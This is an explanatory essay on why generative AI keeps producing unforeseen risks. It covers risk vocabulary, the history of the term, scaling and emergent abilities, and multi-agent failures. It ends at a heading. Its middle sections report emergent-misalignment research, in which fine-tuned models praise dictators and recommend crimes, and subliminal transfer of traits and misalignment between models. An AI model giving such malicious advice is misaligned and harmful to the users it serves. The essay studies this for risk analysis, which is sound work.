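# Unknown unknowns in generative AI risk: why surprises are expected and how far risk identification can reduce them

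## What an unknown unknown is

An unknown unknown is a risk that a particular person or organisation has not thought of, and so has not tested for or prepared for. Engineers were using the phrase by the 1950s. AI safety researchers now apply it to generative AI, where systems keep failing in ways their makers did not foresee.

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output matches the patterns in a vast collection of examples, rather than by writing a rule for each reply. They then train it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The same model may draft a contract for one user, correct a student's physics and advise someone going through a divorce, so no one can list in advance everything people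 will ask it to do.

The basic vocabulary of risk comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) set out ISO's definitions and examine how well they fit the most capable AI systems. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a dangerous microbe. The wider term "risk source" covers anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, including things that are harmless in themselves, such as poor data or confusion about who decides. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is its effect on somebody's objectives. ISO defines risk in two ways. The general risk management standard, ISO 31000, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. The safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines it by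 the probability and severity of harm, which is usually what people mean by the risks of an AI system.

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The underlying model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods is a hazard, and stating a wrong dose is a failure mode. A customer taking that dose is the event, and the resulting poisoning is the consequence. The size of the risk depends on how often this would happen and how severe the harm would be.

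ISO defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". An organisation first settles what it is trying to protect, then identifies risks, analyses how likely and how severe each one is, decides which it can accept, and reduces the rest. It usually records the risks in a list called a risk register. The later stages all work from that list, so a risk missed during identification gets no estimate and no safeguard, unless a safeguard built for something else happens to cover it.

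### The four combinations

In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, Smithson traces the familiar two-by-two table of knowns and unknowns to a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin. Here is the table for the pharmacy chain in the weeks before the chatbot goes live.

| Combination | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The people who decide have named the risk and have good evidence of its size | Tests have shown how often the chatbot gets the price of a medicine wrong |
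| Known unknown | They have named the risk, but its likelihood or size is uncertain | The chatbot may invent a dose, and nobody can say how often customers would act on it |
| Unknown known | Someone in or near the organisation knows of the risk, but the people who decide do not | A call-centre worker on the trial has seen the chatbot reveal another customer's prescription, and her report has gone no further than her supervisor |
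| Unknown unknown | Nobody there has thought of the risk | All the testers wrote in English, and it has occurred to no one that the chatbot's safeguards might fail in Somali |

Welsh points out in *What do you know?* that an unknown unknown becomes a known unknown as soon as anyone thinks of an example. No example in the last row of the table could therefore be an unknown unknown for the reader, and the Somali case is one only for the imaginary staff.

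Writers also disagree about the third row, unknown knowns. The magazine Aerospace America quotes the social scientist Steve Rayner, who defines them as "the things we don't admit that we know", and adds the example of engineers who inherit formulas and safety margins from earlier generations. In the table, the term means knowledge that exists but has not been passed on. The leaked prescription would surprise the executive who approves the launch as much as the failure in Somali would, but the two belong in separate rows because their remedies differ. People in the chain can fix the first problem by passing on a message, whereas the second requires somebody to think of a new question.

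### From aircraft brakes to the Pentagon podium

Engineers were already familiar with the distinction between known and unknown unknowns in the 1950s, according to *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). In the 1960s it entered the debate over why American defence contractors kept overrunning their budgets. Their trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, sponsored a study in 1968 that blamed the government's purchasing rules. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the OSD Historical Office's official history of Pentagon weapons buying, recounts the argument of one participant, Hudson Drake of the aircraft maker North American Rockwell. Drake argued that contractors knew about some technical problems, expected to solve them, and could estimate their cost quite precisely. Other problems were "unanticipated unknowns", and nobody could estimate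 their cost. The history gives the example of the C-5A, a large Air Force transport plane, for which engineers had to develop new beryllium brakes after standard carbon or alloy steel ones proved inadequate. Drake thought nothing could "crumble the pyramid so rapidly and thoroughly" as a few important surprises of this sort, because one wrong estimate fed into the next.

To prevent such surprises, a 1965 Department of Defense directive barred the department from signing a contract for engineering development until the basic technology was well enough established. Drake replied that no existing procedure could guarantee this for any project of more than trivial size, and that every project the association had reviewed needed substantial technical revision during development. He may well have been right, but his industry had an interest in that conclusion, because a contractor can hardly be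 blamed for an overrun that no one could have foreseen. According to the same history, competition for funds regularly produced overoptimistic estimates. The dispute over which surprises were unavoidable and which were just convenient to describe that way is therefore about as old as the phrase. By 1969 the industry had nicknamed unknown unknowns "unk-unks".

US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld brought the phrase to the general public on 12 February 2002. In CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that no direct link existed. Rumsfeld answered that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that history shows the last to be the difficult ones. When a reporter asked,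 "is this an unknown unknown?", Rumsfeld would not say which it was. Another reporter objected a little later that the original question was whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, which was not unknowable.

The reporters had a point. The supposed link between Iraq and terrorists was at most a known unknown, because someone had just named it. The idea makes more sense in light of where Rumsfeld got it. In the author's note to his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he recalls hearing a version of the phrase from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when they served together on a commission on ballistic missiles in the late 1990s. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity to mean that it was not happening. A developer can make the same mistake when tests find no problems. Those results give reassurance only to the extent that the testers looked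 hard and in the right places, and they give hardly any about a failure mode that nobody thought to test.

### Neighbouring ideas

Frank Knight drew a related distinction much earlier in economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. On the usual reading, someone facing Knight's uncertainty can name the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. The pharmacy chain faces this kind of uncertainty about invented doses, because it has identified the outcome but has no record from which to estimate how often customers would be harmed. On this reading, both risk and uncertainty involve only outcomes that somebody has already thought of. Faulkner and colleagues criticise much of the economics of uncertainty on these grounds, saying that it concentrates on possibilities people can state and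 neglects those they never imagine. However, this reading of Knight is open to dispute. In *Knightian Uncertainty*, the economist Klein (2011) interprets Knight's idea of judgement as applying precisely when a person cannot specify the set of possibilities, which would mean that Knight's uncertainty also includes unknown unknowns.

The black swan, which the essayist Nassim Taleb made famous in a 2007 book, is a narrower idea. Faulkner and colleagues quote Taleb's definition. A black swan lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and afterwards people make up explanations that make it look predictable. An unknown unknown need not be extreme. If the pharmacy's chatbot turned out to drop the accents from customers' names, that might be an unknown unknown too, though its impact would be small. A black swan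 can also be something that someone has already thought of. If one member of a team raises a possibility that the rest dismiss as absurd, and it then happens with terrible effect, it could fit Taleb's definition even though the team had named it and misjudged it.

Machine-learning researchers also use "unknown unknown" to mean a prediction that is confident and wrong. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, gives each answer a score that its operators read as a degree of confidence. Suppose a clinic uses one to sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious, and sends every picture that scores under 90 per cent to a doctor. A blurred picture labelled "harmless" at 55 per cent goes to the doctor and counts as a known unknown. But if the classifier labels a cancerous mole "harmless" at 99 per cent, perhaps because the training pictures included hardly any skin of that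 colour, no doctor sees the picture, and the error is an unknown unknown. Researchers have devised ways of searching for such errors, because the confidence score doesn't reveal them.

The nearest human equivalent to a model's confident error is what Smithson calls a false conviction, something people mistakenly believe they know about. Smithson thinks the distinction between false convictions and things people are wholly unaware of is probably the most important one among unknown unknowns. It matters here because the machine-learning sense of the term concerns what the model gets confidently wrong, whereas the general sense concerns what the people responsible don't know. A clinic may know that its classifier makes confident errors on dark skin, and may even have counted them. Those errors are unknown unknowns in the machine-learning sense, but they don't surprise the clinic. Generative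 models complicate this further because the probability a language model assigns to each next word doesn't measure whether a statement is true, and an invented dose can read as smoothly as a correct one.

### Unknown to whom, and when

So whether something is an unknown unknown depends on the person and the moment. Welsh argues that knowledge exists in individual minds, and that what matters is whether a particular person has it at a particular time. Welsh gives the example of a driver who tries to list all the reasons why a car might fail to start. The list leaves out causes the driver has never heard of. It may also leave out an empty tank, which the driver knows about but did not recall. Both omissions have the same effect when the driver estimates how likely each cause is, because neither cause gets an estimate. Faulkner and colleagues build this into their definition of a known unknown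 as a gap that a person knows about and is aware of at the time that matters, for instance while weighing a decision. Under this definition, a failure mode that a developer's staff discussed two years ago and then forgot is not a known unknown.

A 2002 work on systems engineering by Alexander Kossiakoff, quoted in A Way with Words' dictionary entry *unk-unk*, separates known unknowns from unk-unks by when engineers find them. Known unknowns are the problem areas that engineers identify at the start of a project, and unk-unks are those they discover during development.

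Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is being described. Rumsfeld's memoir calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown in American experience, but the people who carried them out knew the plan. For that reason, Smithson insists on keeping track of who is attributing ignorance to whom. One person can point out what another has overlooked, but nobody can name a particular thing they are currently overlooking, because naming it would require thinking of it. A person or company can sensibly believe only the general statement that it has overlooked some things, and it needs other people to learn what they are. Smithson recommends the company of people whose knowledge differs from one's own, but observes that most of us prefer friends who share our blind spots.

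Organisations complicate this further because they consist of many people who know different things. Asked about knowledge that sits somewhere in a firm, Welsh replies that it has to count as an unknown if the person making the decision lacks it. That describes the decision correctly, but it omits a useful fact about the firm, which is that the call-centre worker could have told the decision-maker.

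### When "harmful advice" is on the list

Whether a risk is an unknown unknown depends on how specifically someone must describe it before we say they thought of it. Suppose the pharmacy chain's risk register has an entry for harmful advice. The team tests the chatbot on two thousand single questions about medicines, and it does well. After the launch, a customer talks to it for an hour. Near the beginning, she mentions her child's dose but puts the decimal point in the wrong place. The chatbot doesn't correct the mistake, and forty messages later it uses the wrong dose to work out a week's schedule. This was an unknown unknown only if the entry for harmful advice was too general to count as having thought of it.

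The company could say no, because this is harmful advice, which was on the list. Faulkner and colleagues distinguish a gap in someone's knowledge from the values that might fill it. A gambler who has met only European roulette knows that she does not know where the ball will land, and she has imagined every number from 0 to 36. If the wheel is American, it also has a pocket marked 00, which she has never imagined. Where the ball will land is still a known unknown, even though she has not imagined every possible answer. Similarly, what harmful advice the chatbot might give was a known unknown, and the copied decimal error was a possible answer that the company had not imagined.

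The argument so far sets no limit on how general a register entry can be. A register whose only entry was "something goes wrong" would cover every future accident, so nothing would count as a surprise. But if an entry had to contain the chatbot's exact words, every bad answer would be an unknown unknown and the term would be useless.

The sensible level is probably that of the failure mode, and failure modes can be distinguished by their causes and by the tests that would catch them. Two wrong doses that stem from the same gap in the model's knowledge of pharmacology belong to one failure mode, and asking more single questions would find both. The decimal error belongs to another. It happens because the chatbot builds on whatever the user said earlier, and catching it takes a long conversation with a mistake planted in it. Nobody at the company had thought of that cause or that test, so this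 failure mode was an unknown unknown, although the heading it fell under was a known unknown. A company can tell which kind of unknown it faced by checking whether the entry in its register ever led anyone to do something that would have exposed the failure.

### Knowable and unknowable

In *A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management* (2014), Ramasesh and Browning describe known unknowns as uncertainties that a manager can express as probabilities and handle by conventional risk management. They distinguish these from unknown unknowns, some of which are knowable because someone could have uncovered them with reasonable effort and present knowledge. In their 2015 *MIT Sloan Management Review* article, *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management*, they write that many so-called unknown unknowns are just "things no one has bothered to find out".

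*Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* (Browning, 2019) lists six features of a project that make unknown unknowns more likely. Complexity grows with the number and variety of a system's parts and of the links between them. Complicatedness is how hard it is for the particular people involved, given their experience, to understand the project and anticipate what it will do, and novelty increases it. Dynamism is the system's tendency to change. Equivocality is imprecise information. Mindlessness is Browning's term for mental barriers that stop people from noticing, such as relying too heavily on past experience, missing weak signals or ignoring unwelcome input. Project pathologies are conditions that keep problems hidden, such as unclear expectations and cultures that punish people for reporting problems or put some subjects off limits.

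Browning then pairs each of the six features with each of six places where it may operate: the project's intended result, the work, the people, the tools, the goals and the surroundings. This gives a grid of 36 combinations to check. For the pharmacy chain, the combination of dynamism and tools might prompt someone to ask what happens when the supplier updates the model underneath the chatbot, though they would have to find the answer outside the grid.

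Browning estimates that "many, perhaps even most" unknown unknowns are knowable. He points to investigations of shuttle disasters, derailments, terrorist attacks and budget overruns, which commonly find that someone on the project had the vital knowledge but that it never reached the top. His estimate is a judgement rather than a count, and there are two reasons to lower it. First, the cases in which somebody already knew are unknown knowns in the table above. They show that communication failed, but they are weak evidence of how much a fresh search would have found. Browning's other source of surprises, unforeseen interactions between familiar parts, is more relevant to that question. Second, hindsight can distort an investigation. Smithson describes experiments from the 1970s in which people estimated the chances of coming political events and later had to recall their estimates. When an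 event had happened, they tended to remember having thought it more likely than they had. An investigator who knows the outcome is open to the same error, and will tend to find that the disaster was knowable. Like Browning, Kim (2012) finds in *Characterizing unknown unknowns* that many unidentified risks could have been identified, but maintains that nobody can identify all risks in advance.

Even on a cautious estimate, there is plenty to gain from looking for risks. Browning asks students which of two very similar projects is riskier, one with 100 identified risks or one with none, and remarks that many executives seem to wrongly pick the first. A long list is a sign that somebody searched, and the dangers on it would exist even if nobody had written them down.

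But a search can only find what present evidence, tests or expertise can reveal. The pharmacy chain could learn about the Somali failure in an afternoon by hiring a translator. Other failures depend on a trick that some user will invent next year, or on how the chatbot will deal with another company's software that nobody has written yet. The facts that would reveal these failures do not exist yet, so more testers and longer checklists will not find them. The chain can only prepare in a general way, by limiting what the chatbot can do and watching closely enough to notice trouble early. A new method of inspecting models or a larger budget can make more unknown unknowns discoverable. At any given moment, though, the staff cannot tell which kind they have left, because a search that has stopped finding anything may have exhausted what was knowable or may have been looking in the wrong place.

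## Why generative AI is expected to surprise its makers

All complicated products occasionally surprise their makers, but many AI researchers argue that even a careful developer of generative AI should expect unknown unknowns to keep turning up, because of how these models are made and how people use them. The argument has four premises. Developers can forecast a model's average error before they train it, but not which particular abilities it will have. Training a model to do one thing can change its behavior in other areas. Users and businesses use models in ways the developer never imagined. Finally, a system of interacting parts can fail even though each part works as intended. Each premise could be true even if the others were false, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

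### Average error is easier to predict than particular abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early version of the argument. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that came next. Average loss over a broad collection of text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers in the model that training adjusts). This relationship, called a scaling law, lets a company estimate how much a given budget will reduce average loss.

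A company can't tell from a model's overall average performance what the model will be able to do on a particular task. Versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, which is harder to predict for a particular day than for a season. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change fast while the overall average barely moves.

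*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One of its examples shows how experts can misread a failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google later got above-chance scores by training a much larger model, without the suggested redesign.

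Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, following $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$, which also changes smoothly. But if an answer is $L$ tokens long and earns a point only when every token is right, the chance of a point is about $p^L$, treating the tokens as independent. For a ten-token answer, that gives:

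| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The right-hand column shows steady improvement, but a researcher who looks only at the middle column sees an ability appear suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jump disappeared. When they wrote many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

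That claim was too strong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a model can improve on some gradual scores just by learning how often each option tends to be correct, without learning anything about the questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which performance still jumps when the scoring changes, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet. The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters, as when a single wrong digit gives a customer of the pharmacy chain the wrong dose.

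Work from 2025 and 2026 has settled part of the dispute. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers and the order in which it sees the data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, mostly successes and mostly failures, and the clusters remained under a gradual score, so the jumps were real. However, the share of successful models rose gradually with size, which means that some smaller models had the ability too, by luck. A company that trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes. In a related test with multiple-choice questions, the seed mattered a lot for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and little for one with 1.5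 billion. Luck may therefore matter mainly near the size at which an ability appears, but nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times to check.

A model's performance on particular tasks remains difficult to forecast, even with the better methods. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). They also found that modest changes in set-up could make a smooth trend erratic, though they allow that better technique might fix some of this. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, improved the technique and recovered scaling laws for loss from models as small as 4 million parameters by trying hundreds of training settings. But they report that careful scoring reduces the irregularity on particular tasks without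 eliminating it. Developers also train models further after the main run, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this leaves large differences between models that used similar amounts of computing power.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. In 30 small language models, the time at which one internal component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired a later ability. The component typically formed about 15 per cent of the training run before the ability appeared. The method works for abilities that researchers have already named and whose internal precursors they have found, so it would help little with abilities nobody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability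 are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

This dispute matters less for unknown unknowns, though, because both sides are arguing about existing tests. Even if every ability improved smoothly, a developer would see this only for the abilities it had thought to measure, and the average loss would not identify the others.

### Training on one subject can change behaviour on another

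The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and later in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security hole (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users had not asked for insecure code. After this training, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators and recommended crimes, according to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

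Betley and colleagues used another AI model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how free it was of malice, and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. On eight questions, which they had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

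They also trained models for comparison. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in a model trained on secure code or in one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The teaching comparison is more informative because its code was nearly identical to the original insecure code and only the apparent intention behind it differed.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing their result, and that the answers showed it was highly unexpected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* also reports that the experts failed to predict it, and adds that the survey was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had committed to its design beforehand. The survey is therefore better evidence of surprise than the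 usual recollections, which hindsight can distort in either direction.

A reader who commented on Turner and colleagues' online summary doubted that there was much to explain. The reader noted that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to the questions fixed in advance 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 per cent for a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, which researchers had trained to go along with harmful requests. On this view, the striking result depends on hand-picked questions.

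Later experiments support the effect but show that it varies between models and datasets. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it and extended it to wrong advice in eight other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly, while models trained on correct advice stayed aligned. Turner and colleagues used harmful advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports to produce misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and found some effect even in a model with half a billion parameters. Results with insecure code are less consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) judged more than a million responses from GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the other 12 showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In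 Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the teaching version of the data produced slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure version, the reverse of the original finding.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model every few steps during fine-tuning, and found that the models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. They therefore call the effect an avoidable training artefact. But they found the safe stopping points by testing the saved copies for misalignment on unrelated prompts, and a developer who had never heard of the effect would have had no reason to run that test.

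Similar caution applies to quick repairs. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports a fast recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers.

Researchers still don't agree on why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. Nadaf contrasts two accounts. In one, many competently bad answers serve as evidence about the character giving them, and the model draws on that character everywhere. In the other, the adjustments that make the model worse at one task also affect others. Nadaf's experiments favour the first. Blocking a pattern of internal activity associated with a reckless persona during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, although it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Wang and colleagues found a comparable "toxic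 persona" pattern in GPT-4o. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open because each account rests on different models and data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in experiments with artificial tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks the original model had learned well. None of this yet lets a developer predict what a new set of training examples will change beyond the task it teaches.

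Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, makes such problems harder to find by reading the training data. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although nothing in them referred to birds. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can pass between models in the same way. The owl effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same underlying model, but companies often train new versions on the output of closely related models.

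### Users and deployers create risks the developer never sees

A language model accepts any text, so its users aren't limited to what buttons and menus allow, as they are in a conventional program. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which let them use the game for general access to GPT-3.

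They also tested whether language models could predict if a defendant will commit another crime, a use they consider wrong in principle. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida dataset and compared the answers with those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS. When the description included the defendant's race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new offence was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. No one had designed the model for this task, and no one would have known about its ability or its bias without thinking to test for them.

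Businesses add risks of their own when they connect a model to their records, staff and customers. In January 2026, van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, who work with MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, sorted generative AI risks into two kinds in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*. They drew on 62 interviews with data and technology executives at 41 organisations. Embedded risks come with the technology and exist before the organisation decides anything. Enacted risks arise from the organisation's choices about how to set up and use it. At the pharmacy chain, the model's tendency to invent doses is embedded, while the possibility that it will reveal a customer's prescription is enacted, because it arose only when somebody connected the chatbot to the records.

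A hypothetical example from van der Meulen and colleagues shows how an enacted risk can stay hidden. A company lets a chatbot search its internal documents, and a manager who asks about typical salaries for a job gets the pay of senior executives. The manager always had permission to open those files but didn't know where to find them. The model's developer could not discover this problem because the fault lies in the company's file permissions. One executive told the researchers that users sometimes do have access to more than they realized. A problem can also arise from both kinds of risk together, such as when a supplier's update stops a deployer's carefully tested instructions from working. One executive said that a model provider forbids its employees to show customers a slide deck more than 48 hours old because the product changes so quickly.

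The interviews show what executives worry about, not how often these things happen. A more general objection is that an endless variety of uses need not mean an endless variety of failure modes. Nobody can list all the uses of email or spreadsheets either. A few weaknesses, such as invented facts and leaked data, might cause most of the harm, and a safeguard against one of them could cover thousands of uses. This is a good reason not to treat every new use as a new danger. But what counts as a failure often depends on circumstances that only the deployer can see, and many deployers have no one whose job is to look. The premise therefore holds most firmly for risks the developer doesn't know about, some of which will be obvious to a call-centre worker.

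### Parts that work alone can fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A stuck valve and a misleading light are ordinary faults, but together they produced a situation the operators had never met and could not interpret in time.

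Perrow argued that accidents like this are to be expected in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly and automatically from the last, leaving little time to notice a problem and stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. When something goes wrong in one university department, there is usually time to fix it. Perrow called serious accidents "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

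AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions such as searching a database or placing an order, are a plausible source of surprises. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs three agents. The first talks to customers and updates their records, the second sends repeat prescriptions when the records suggest that a customer is running low, and the third cancels duplicate orders. A customer with a heart condition tells the first agent that he has lost a bottle of pills. It records that he has none left, and the second agent correctly sends a replacement. The third detects two deliveries in one month and cancels the next one, so he runs out of medicine. Each agent did what its designers wanted and would have passed a test on its own.

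The agents clearly meet the condition of complexity. They communicate in ordinary language, which two agents can interpret differently, and the number of possible tool combinations grows quickly as tools are added. An agent with 20 tools can combine them into 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which it uses them. Van der Meulen and colleagues warn that agents may reuse access granted for one task in another, "enabling actions that were never evaluated in combination". They also describe "autonomy creep", in which an organisation hands over one small task after another without reconsidering who is responsible for the whole.

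Whether agents are tightly coupled depends more on the people who deploy them. An agent can place an order in seconds, and a chain of agents can act before any employee has read the first message. But the pharmacy could hold every cancellation for a day or require a pharmacist to approve it. Few operators of a nuclear reactor can add slack so easily. However, businesses are under pressure to skip such checks, because they adopt agents largely to save the time the checks take.

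Perrow's theory also lacks an agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. Other researchers point to organisations that have run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. For AI agents, the evidence so far is mostly analogy and interviews, with no accident rates for comparing tightly coupled systems with loosely coupled ones.

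### Bad forecasts and questions nobody asked

People sometimes cite the poor record of AI forecasts as proof that AI is full of unknown unknowns. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of 172 questions resolved so far. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI tests in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

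These forecasts were bad, but the Olympiad result was a known unknown rather than an unknown unknown. The organisers had asked every participant how likely it was, and the participants' answers were far too low. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got. Better forecasting methods can remedy bad forecasts, and even a fairly crude one would have helped. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though according to the review, the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

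Forecasters in a tournament can be scored only on questions the organisers thought of, so the results are little evidence of how many questions the organisers missed. The survey on emergent misalignment has the same limitation. Once Betley and colleagues had asked the experts about their experiment, any error the experts made would be a bad forecast rather than an unknown unknown. The unknown unknown existed earlier, when a company could fine-tune a model on flawed code without anyone thinking to ask the model about anything other than code.

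The forecasting record does matter indirectly. A developer who expects a model to gain an ability later than it does may also put off thinking about how that ability could go wrong, because people tend not to ask questions about situations they expect to be decades away.

### When "unpredictable" means that nobody looked

Browning suspected that many unknown unknowns are things nobody bothered to find out, and some surprises in AI fit that description. GPT-3's smaller versions seemed unable to do arithmetic until Schaeffer and colleagues gave them more questions. Eight questions were enough to expose emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that their "toxic persona" signal could sometimes reveal a bad training procedure before the model's sampled answers did. A company that calls a failure unpredictable may be excusing its failure to run a quick test, much as defence contractors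 could excuse themselves by blaming overruns on unforeseeable technical problems.

The objection most weakens the argument from emergent abilities. Once a developer has identified a possible ability, it can test smaller models, choose a sensitive metric and watch for early signs, so it should not be surprised if the ability appears. The argument then supports only the narrower claim that nobody has identified every ability that could emerge.

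This objection is weaker against the argument from training. Testing for a behavior is easy, but someone has to choose which behavior to test for, and the experts who failed to foresee emergent misalignment had no theory suggesting that training a model on insecure code could lead it to praise dictators. Now that researchers have found the link, a competent developer can be expected to test for it. The next unexpected link will probably also be discoverable, but only by someone who happens to test for behavior that seems unrelated to the training.

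Searching harder for risks helps even less with combinations of agents. A company can test the pairs that seem most dangerous, but it cannot test them all, and Perrow's theory doesn't predict which will fail. Estimates of how often such combinations will cause serious accidents are still guesses.

The argument from open-ended use is the strongest, because some of the uses do not exist yet. The pharmacy chain can hire translators, read its chatbot's conversations and check who has access to which files, but it cannot test the chatbot against a shopping agent that another company will release next spring and that customers will use to order their medicines.

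## Three surprises and who knew what beforehand

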